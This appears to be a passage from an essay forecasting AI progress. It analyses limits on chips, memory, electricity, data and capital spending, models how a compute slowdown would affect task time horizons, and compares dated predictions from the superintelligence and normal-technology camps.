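So far companies have been less patient than that. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute stock would grow about 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September, so it isn't waiting to see what each stage earns. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years,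 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft did cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and the longest waits, for new chip factories, are still to come.

### Chips, memory, electricity and data in late 2026

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may just be a dip in sales before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

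Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of its chips, which they can do only for a while. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. The world's capacity has since grown more slowly, increasing 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

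If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the world's AI chip capacity and quadrupled theirs each year while the total grew 2.6-fold, their share would rise about 1.54-fold a year. By autumn 2029 they would need every AI chip in the world. Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories will keep their own chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic will have to grow more slowly before then unless chip production grows much faster. Of all the reasons to expect a slowdown by about 2030, this one depends least on guesses about technology or investors.

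Memory may hold back chip production. In 2024 Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, as the limits on AI chip production, and it found that they still were in 2025. By December 2026 the shortage had spread to ordinary electronics. The market researcher IDC estimated, according to Android Authority, that AI orders and supply agreements took up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026. AI companies could at most double their supply by outbidding all other buyers, and would then have to wait for memory makers to expand.

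Electricity looks like less of a constraint than it did in 2024, at least at individual sites. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, one site will pass the 6 gigawatts in Epoch's 2024 calculation around the end of 2028. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has already done.

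Supplying the whole industry with power is harder. Epoch and EPRI found it plausible that AI power capacity would exceed 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, with half of it in the United States, equal to nearly 5 per cent of the country's generating capacity.

*AI in 2030* concluded that compute was a tighter limit than data, though the slow growth of human writing once looked like a serious limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, and Epoch expected it to grow by only half by 2030. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. At the recent growth rate of 2.7-fold a year, training sets would outgrow the web around 2028. But developers can also use images, video and model-generated text, and reasoning models learn largely from their own attempts at problems. Patel found that better filtering and artificial data explained much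 of the recent progress in initial training, which supports that conclusion about compute.

### How long can companies keep paying?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Most of the increase since then has gone to AI data centres, and the increase has been larger than forecasters expected. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) reported a common forecast that spending by these four companies and Oracle would rise 36 per cent in 2026, to just over $600 billion. By October 2026, the four alone were planning to spend $720–740 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald.

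At the top of that range, spending will have risen by about 80 per cent in a year. If it rose at the same rate for four more years, the four companies would spend

$740 billion × (740 ÷ 410)^4 ≈ $7.9 trillion

in 2030. Epoch AI's estimate that $1 trillion is almost 1 per cent of world output implies an output of roughly $110 trillion. The table assumes that this grows by 5 per cent a year in dollar terms, including inflation.

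| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 0.7% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 2.0% |
| 2029 | $4.4 trillion | 3.4% |
| 2030 | $7.9 trillion | 5.9% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways, so in 2030 four companies would account for more than a fifth of all investment. By 2036, they would be spending more than the world produces.

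Technology companies would run short of electricity first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Spending from 2027 to 2030 would total about $16 trillion. If three quarters of that went on AI, it would pay for 240 gigawatts at that price, about half the average output of US power plants in 2023.

Growth of 80 per cent a year is therefore very unlikely to last until 2030, and it may slow next year. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of 35 per cent, though some in the industry expect $1.3 trillion.

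The companies' own cash no longer covers their spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI noted that capital spending at these four and Oracle was growing by about 70 per cent a year, and cash from their operations by 23 per cent. It projected that spending would overtake operating cash in the third quarter. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of the year the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and took in $542.9 billion from operations, the first such shortfall in records going back to 2011. If spending and operating cash kept growing at those rates, the companies would have to find about $1 trillion from lenders, shareholders or savings in 2028.

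Investors have become nervous about AI spending. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the loss partly to that spending and partly to a poor forecast from Intel. S&P Global Ratings expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). For their cash flow to recover, spending would have to grow more slowly than income from AI and the companies' other businesses.

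The best evidence that money won't run out soon is the lending behind Anthropic's building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, which Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, lenders put up $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion had no such protection and carried 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt.

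So a young company with fast-growing revenue can borrow tens of billions, but that doesn't mean the industry can borrow trillions. The data centre part of the deal relied on Google's guarantee, and Google's parent company spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter. If AI revenue disappointed, borrowers and guarantors could get into financial trouble at the same time.

Cloud revenue is growing quickly for now. In the third quarter, it rose 103 per cent from a year earlier at Google, 48 per cent at Microsoft and 39 per cent at Amazon. This growth could support several more years of rising investment, but revenue would have to keep growing at roughly these rates from a much larger base.

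Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing, because old chips keep working while new ones arrive. Suppose a company has tripled the computing power it buys every year and then keeps its spending flat. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, its total computing power would still grow by 90 per cent in the first year, 64 per cent in the second and 53 per cent in the third. Josh You likewise saw no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029.

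Together, these limits suggest that growth in the training compute of leading models will fall from four- or fivefold a year to between two- and threefold by about 2030. A financial crash could push it lower. Growth could stay at fourfold only if AI sped up the economy enough to pay for the chips.

### What could take the place of more inputs?

If algorithms improve threefold a year while training compute grows 4.2-fold, their combined effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 12.5 each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 57 per cent of this growth and algorithms for 43 per cent. If compute growth fell to 1.9-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, total progress would slow by only about a third on the same scale.

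Progress in algorithms may slow too, since researchers need chips to test them. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched much better-equipped rivals with a clever design, but Epoch AI found that its most effective innovations work best with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier algorithmic gains.

Forecasts that extrapolate compute can also miss new methods. *AI in 2030* said that scaling had so far brought little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. About a year later, AI models were proving famous conjectures. More compute helped, but a forecaster who looked only at inputs would not have predicted this.

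Running a model is getting cheaper even faster than training one. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch summary gave rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within eighteen months, that had fallen to 0.04 cents. Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents. Capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

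Lower prices let companies use far more AI with the same chips, which matters a great deal for the economy. They do less to advance the most capable models, since answering the same questions more cheaply doesn't enable a model to answer harder ones. Cheaper use can also increase the competition for chips, and a company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for AI-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

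The remaining candidate is AI that does the research itself, which could make up for scarce chips only if better thinking can replace many of the experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows how much the need for experiments might limit this. Under one common assumption, even unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress by no more than about 30-fold.

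### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the argument about inputs into a forecast of METR's time horizons. They began with two assumptions. A model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. They then used the fact that horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that

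growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of horizons.

They checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at different sizes. Horizons rose with compute nearly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. The researchers didn't consider two families decisive.

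The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, which grows more slowly after about 2028. This slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the growth they require falls in the slow period.

Their equations can also show how much horizon growth depends on whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. The table starts from horizons that double every four months, about the recent rate, and applies the growth rates from the earlier breakdown of training compute.

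| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Doubling time if algorithms slow in step |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.7-fold | 4.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 1.9-fold | 5.8 months | 8.8 months |
| 1.35-fold | 7.2 months | 19 months |

For a model that can complete 12-hour tasks, task length must double almost four more times to reach a working month of 167 hours. At 4.2-fold growth, that takes 15 months. If computing power grew only through better chips, it would take a little over two years if algorithms improved independently of computing power, and six years if they did not.

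Recent history doesn't fit the strict version of the model, in which growth in horizons is always proportional to growth in compute. The doubling time of horizons has fallen from about seven months to about four, which means the growth rate has risen by 75 per cent. To match that, compute growth would have had to rise from 4.2-fold a year to about 12-fold, and it didn't come close. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration.

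Something else must have contributed, whether a one-off gain from training models to reason or continuing help from AI. If it was a one-off gain, the rule could hold again from now on. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot replace experiments, although the possibility that they can matters most to the forecasts. Its delays are best read as what would happen if the sceptics were right that they cannot.

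### What would a slowdown reveal?

Until now, companies have increased compute, staff and AI assistance together, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed to AI progress. If compute growth drops while the other two keep rising, the effects of the three will be easier to separate.

A slowdown in orders would take time to affect AI training. A company that stopped increasing its orders in 2027 would still be opening data centres in 2028 and 2029, and its stock of chips would keep growing. Training and releasing a model on those chips takes several more months. Measuring growth in training inputs accurately therefore requires figures for the compute used to train each model, which companies mostly keep secret, as well as spending announcements.

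If growth in training compute slowed to less than twofold a year but time horizons in real work kept doubling every four or five months for another two years, AI would have avoided what happened to aircraft. This would be good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, provided that developers' staff had also stopped growing quickly. If developers had instead hired thousands more researchers, human ideas could explain the continued progress.

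If horizons instead levelled off a year or two after compute growth fell, that would mean inputs had driven most of the progress, as the comparison with aviation suggests. The reason for the fall would still matter, because a credit crisis or a law could interrupt investment for a few years without showing that more compute had stopped helping. Progress could then pick up again when the money returned. If companies had the money but chose not to spend it because a larger model wasn't worth the cost, AI would resemble the supersonic airliner much more closely.

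A stall while training compute was still growing fourfold a year would be stronger evidence against the forecasts than either of these, because a shortage of inputs couldn't explain it.

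## What do the rival views predict, and by when?

Growth in training inputs may not slow until about 2030, but other evidence could favor one of the rival views sooner. People on both sides have made forecasts that specify dates, including several published in November 2026. Some could turn out wrong within a year, while others couldn't be clearly wrong until the 2070s.

### What makes an observation informative?

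An observation helps to decide between two views only if it was more likely on one of them than on the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability on one view ÷ probability on the other)

Suppose someone gives even odds to the superintelligence perspective and the normal-technology view, and then an event occurs that had a 40 per cent chance under the first and a 10 per cent chance under the second. Because the event was four times as likely under the superintelligence perspective, the odds move to 4:1 in its favour, a probability of 80 per cent. A sceptic who started at 10 per cent would move to 31 per cent.

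If the event doesn't happen, the change is much smaller. The chance of that was 60 per cent under the superintelligence perspective and 90 per cent under the normal-technology view, so someone who started with equal confidence in the two would still give the superintelligence perspective a 40 per cent chance of being right. A missed forecast is strong evidence against a view only if the event was nearly certain by that date under that view.

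Benchmark records are weak evidence for either view, because both camps expect them. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, people from both camps agreed that AI might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. If a new record has a 95 per cent chance on one view and a 90 per cent chance on the other, someone who thought the two views equally likely should raise the first only to 51 per cent. Epoch AI noted that expecting human-level AI to arrive late doesn't require expecting slow progress on benchmarks. But people in its survey who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so benchmarks still provide some evidence.

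Many benchmarks also use tasks that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked programming as on METR's tasks. On typical work inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Together, these figures imply that the time horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked programming as on ordinary work at an AI company.

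Fast-growing revenue also fits either view, because both camps expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. In August, Lifland and colleagues used revenue to estimate when AI would automate programming, but AI could do that and still be a normal technology. Revenue would distinguish the views only if it grew so large that customers had to be buying AI in place of much of their staff. Investment is even weaker evidence, because it mostly reflects what investors believe.

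### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November 2026 distinguishes between the rival views. It defines a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. Lifland and colleagues all think this will probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

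Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and its guess that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which roughly matches 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 per cent.

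They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | What it extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate at which AI has become better at choosing experiments, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports | Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff say AI gives them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
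| Speed-up per point | The growing boost to research from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Feedback from better software, assuming that it is strong enough for an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model | Only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All of these methods except Davidson's extend a recent trend, so the forecast is partly open to the accusation of projecting the era's leading technology. It covers about a year, compared with fifty for the aviation forecast, so the trend has less time to reach a ceiling. But the acceleration the forecast relies on is only about a year old.

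Anthropic's automation figures give different dates for full automation depending on the curve fitted to them. Claude led about 1 per cent of research in February 2026 and about 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those shares reaches 100 per cent in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches 99 per cent around the start of June 2027. People still supervise the research that Claude leads, so even 100 per cent on this measure might not amount to a superhuman researcher.

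The six methods also provide less confirmation than six independent forecasts would, since most depend on evidence from Anthropic. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were only a factor of 1.3. In that case, AI would account for a factor of about 1.2, and much of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the least trust. When something happens that a model considered very unlikely, either the unlikely thing simply happened or the model is wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match what happened assumes the first explanation. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. In the typical matching simulation, AI chose experiments as well as a median researcher by September 2026. The CRUX experiments found that agents were poor at deciding what to try next, although the experiments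 used models weaker than the best inside AI companies.

The forecast doesn't depend on the aviation enthusiasts' other mistakes. It predicts what AI will be able to do, so it doesn't assume that firms will adopt AI quickly. The limits on chips and money are also less severe over one year than over five.

Others who take the same evidence seriously expect somewhat slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when it is only a serious possibility.

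### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the study of chess programs, doubts that the research loop is strong enough. He discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent.

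Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what better software can achieve with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does all the research, it will use those resources so much more efficiently that research speeds up sharply. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that AI would keep speeding up its own improvement through many tenfold gains. His median date for full automation is 2040.

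Their forecasts are closer than they sound. Evidence four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would move Erdil from 20 per cent to even odds. The outcome in 2029 won't show conclusively which of them is right. An observer who trusts them equally and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50 per cent should put 71 per cent on Kokotajlo's view if the explosion happens, and 62 per cent on Erdil's if it doesn't.

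Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will be able to do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are easy to check, but Kokotajlo should find them at least as likely as Erdil does, because he expects superintelligence that year. If they come true, that would mostly count against people who doubt both men, such as those who think that AI will stay narrow or that robotics will take decades. If they fail, that would be stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's view than Erdil's, because a superintelligence should be able to beat any video game.

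### What both camps expected before 2029

The joint essay in Asterisk came out of two days at a workshop in July 2025. Participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. They could agree about what would happen in the near future and still disagree about what it meant. CSET hosted an expert workshop the same month and reported that some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an extension of ordinary software tools.

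Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen represented *AI 2027* in the essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor represented the normal-technology view. Both sides used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The table compares their shared predictions with the evidence a year later.

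| Shared prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| Before strong AGI, partial automation speeds up AI research, but not dramatically | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which some would call dramatic |
| Before strong AGI, AI can't work independently for long periods | Doubtful, since agents have run six-day research projects, though with poor results |
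| In early 2029, AI still can't discover new science independently | Already wrong if mathematics counts as science |
| At the end of 2029, AI might still fail at booking a flight on an ordinary website | Open |
| Strong AGI probably doesn't arrive before 2029 | Open, but the *AI 2027* team has changed its forecast |
| In early 2029, the world looks basically as it did in 2025 | Open |

Within a year, AI overtook one of their predictions and cast doubt on another, because both camps had expected too little of it. This isn't good evidence for one camp over the other, since both signed the same list. It does suggest that a prediction isn't necessarily accurate just because opponents agree on it.

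Few forecasters used to share the prediction about strong AGI. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. The AI Futures Project now puts the chance of something very similar before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, so the next two years are a much better test than they were in 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that a company won't be able to build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger, because strong AGI will need experience of the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. A model able to replace top staff in most jobs as soon as its training ended would count heavily against them. They accept that strong AGI in widespread use within ten years would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

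According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also gave an earlier test, saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. That period ends this month, but the comment gives no standard of reliability, so people could disagree about whether today's agents qualify.

### Questions that divide forecasters

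In one Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs most. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other's view.

In a later project focused on AI research, METR (2025) and the institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would improve as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured improvement by "effective compute", the increase in computing power that would have achieved the same gain using the old methods.

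Fitting six years of growth into two is a demanding standard. At the recent combined pace of about 12.5-fold a year, it would require growth of nearly 2,000-fold a year. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve more than five times as fast as before. A doubling of progress at Anthropic falls well short of this.

The survey then asked how various test results would change the estimates:

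| Situation | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' change implies that they thought success on such projects was about 2.5 times as likely if a threefold acceleration was coming as if it wasn't. The experts barely changed their forecasts, perhaps because they already expected AI to manage the projects. Both groups thought AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long research problems, would reveal little, since many of them already expected it by 2027. The percentages are only suggestive because there were so few participants, but it makes sense that success on month-long projects would be stronger evidence than success on day-long benchmarks.

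The superforecasters and experts agreed about research but still disagreed widely about society. The survey also asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The superforecasters gave each event less than a 0.5 per cent chance, while the experts gave each more than 18 per cent. A gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress would speed up tenfold. The superforecasters thought that physical and technical barriers would remain and that people would intervene.

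Larger surveys show what specialists outside the two camps expect. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and this happened within a year.

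The panel has underestimated smaller advances too. In a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out, however, that this was five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

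In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had finished. Errors like this are a reason to expect human-level AI at non-physical work somewhat sooner than 2050, the panel's median forecast. They are less relevant to the panel's forecasts of growth and employment, which depend on how people use the technology.

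### Tests for 2027 to 2035

The table below lists tests that could distinguish the superintelligence view from the normal-technology view. Neither camp has published a figure for every test, so many entries are inferences from their arguments.

| By the end of | Test | Superintelligence perspective | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Research speed-up | A leading company improves its models at over three times its 2024–25 pace | About twice that pace, or slower |
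| 2027 | Open-ended research | Experts rate AI's month-long projects as highly as those of top researchers | AI does the engineering well but still chooses poor directions |
| 2027 | Robotics | Robots fold laundry at human speed in unfamiliar homes | They manage it only in prepared settings |
| 2028 | Research speed-up | Two years bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 did | People and experiments keep progress well below that |
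| 2028 | Employment | Several firms with five or fewer staff are worth $10 billion each | Such firms are very rare or don't exist |
| 2028 | Interest rates | Long-term rates, after inflation, rise by several percentage points | They stay within their usual range |
| 2030 | Robotics | General-purpose robots work in many homes and factories, and their number multiplies every year | Most robots still do a few tasks each |
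| 2030 | Employment | AI does most remote work, and jobs in it fall steeply | People move to other tasks, and total employment changes little |
| 2030 | Output growth | Above 5 per cent a year in the United States, and rising | About 2.5 per cent |
| 2035 | Open-ended research | AI directs most research without people | People still choose the goals and judge the results |
| 2035 | Employment | AI outperforms people in nearly every job | People outperform the best AI in many jobs |
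| 2035 | Output growth | At least 10 per cent a year, perhaps over 30 | Below 4 per cent |
| 2035 | Interest rates | High, because growth is high | Ordinary |

Open-ended research is the most useful test for 2027. A better version of the CRUX trial would include dozens of questions instead of two, allow a month for each and use the strongest models. It would also reduce bias by mixing in papers written by people, without telling the graders which were which. If experts still rejected nearly all the AI papers at the end of 2027, it would be hard to believe that AI had become a superhuman researcher.

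Research speed-up is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because AI companies will probably keep hiring people and buying chips, and an outsider can't tell how much of any acceleration comes from AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on equipment instead of people. That share would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive.

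The test involving tiny firms comes from a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that three such firms would exist by the end of 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2032. Their existence would suggest that AI could do most of a company's work, though a stock market bubble could also give firms high valuations even if they did little work.

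Employment figures will probably take longer to show which view is right. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that less than four years will pass between AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and AI clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. He expects AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so superhuman AI could arrive while most people still have their usual jobs. Normal unemployment in 2028 would therefore be little evidence against him.

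Interest rates might respond earlier, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save, and firms with very profitable projects will compete to borrow. A simple version of the economists' standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in income per person

If impatience is 1 per cent and incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If people are sure that incomes will grow by 10 per cent a year, the interest rate is 11 per cent.

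Uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Suppose lenders see a 20 per cent chance that incomes will grow 10 percentage points faster in the last five years of a ten-year loan. On this theory, the loan's interest rate should rise by a little under 1 point. Government deficits or borrowing for data centres could raise rates as much, whichever view is right. A rise of 5 points would be harder to explain without expectations of fast growth, but it would still show only what lenders believed.

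Output growth is the most direct test of whether AI is transforming the economy, but a poor test of whether superintelligence exists. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume very capable AI by 2030, the economists still expected only modest growth. Growth of 2.5 per cent in 2030 would therefore be strong evidence against an economic transformation by then, but much weaker evidence against very capable AI.

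### What could blur the results

A deliberate slowdown could make a forecast miss its date without showing that it was wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 excludes that case, and Mowshowitz also expects later dates if companies or governments limit progress. This condition is reasonable, but forecasters could use it to excuse a wrong forecast. They could prevent that by stating now which slowdowns would count, such as a ban on large training runs or an agreed pause of several months. Release delays caused only by unreliable models should not count, because they are an ordinary difficulty.

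Companies might also keep their best models secret, so public test scores could level off while research inside a company accelerated. Both camps in the joint essay say rapid secret progress would be dangerous and want companies to report capabilities, test results and safety incidents. Such reports would also make the forecasts easier to score. Without them, a lack of public breakthroughs in 2027 would be weaker evidence than it seems that no company had built a superhuman AI researcher.

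If productivity growth began to accelerate moderately in 2027, economic statistics might not show it clearly until 2031, though they would show an explosive acceleration within a year.

Forecasters also change their dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that people mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The *AI 2027* team followed this pattern. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted fully automated programming three to five years later than the team's previous model had. According to a comment on the AI blog Second Thoughts, the team estimated in early 2026 that AI's speed-up of AI software research was only 17 per cent of what *AI 2027* had predicted by then. In November, the team calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

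People should revise their forecasts when they learn something, but a forecaster who keeps moving the date can always seem right if judged only by the latest forecast. Critics should therefore score every dated forecast. They should also check that the forecasts refer to the same milestone. Mowshowitz lists several that people confuse, including AI taking over AI research, AI affecting the physical world, and people losing the ability to change the outcome. These could be years apart.

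Vague milestones also make predictions hard to test. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but has to define for the reader what would make it false. It considers the prediction unlikely to come true, and says it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted what should happen before then.

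The normal-technology view has the opposite problem, because its main predictions take decades to test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which can't be confirmed until about 2075. Until then, slow change will fit their view whether or not AI eventually automates those jobs. By their own criteria, strong AGI in widespread use by 2035 would refute their view, but they have set no comparable test for earlier years. They could set clearer tests by stating the largest research speed-up they think possible by 2028 and listing jobs they don't expect AI to do by 2030.
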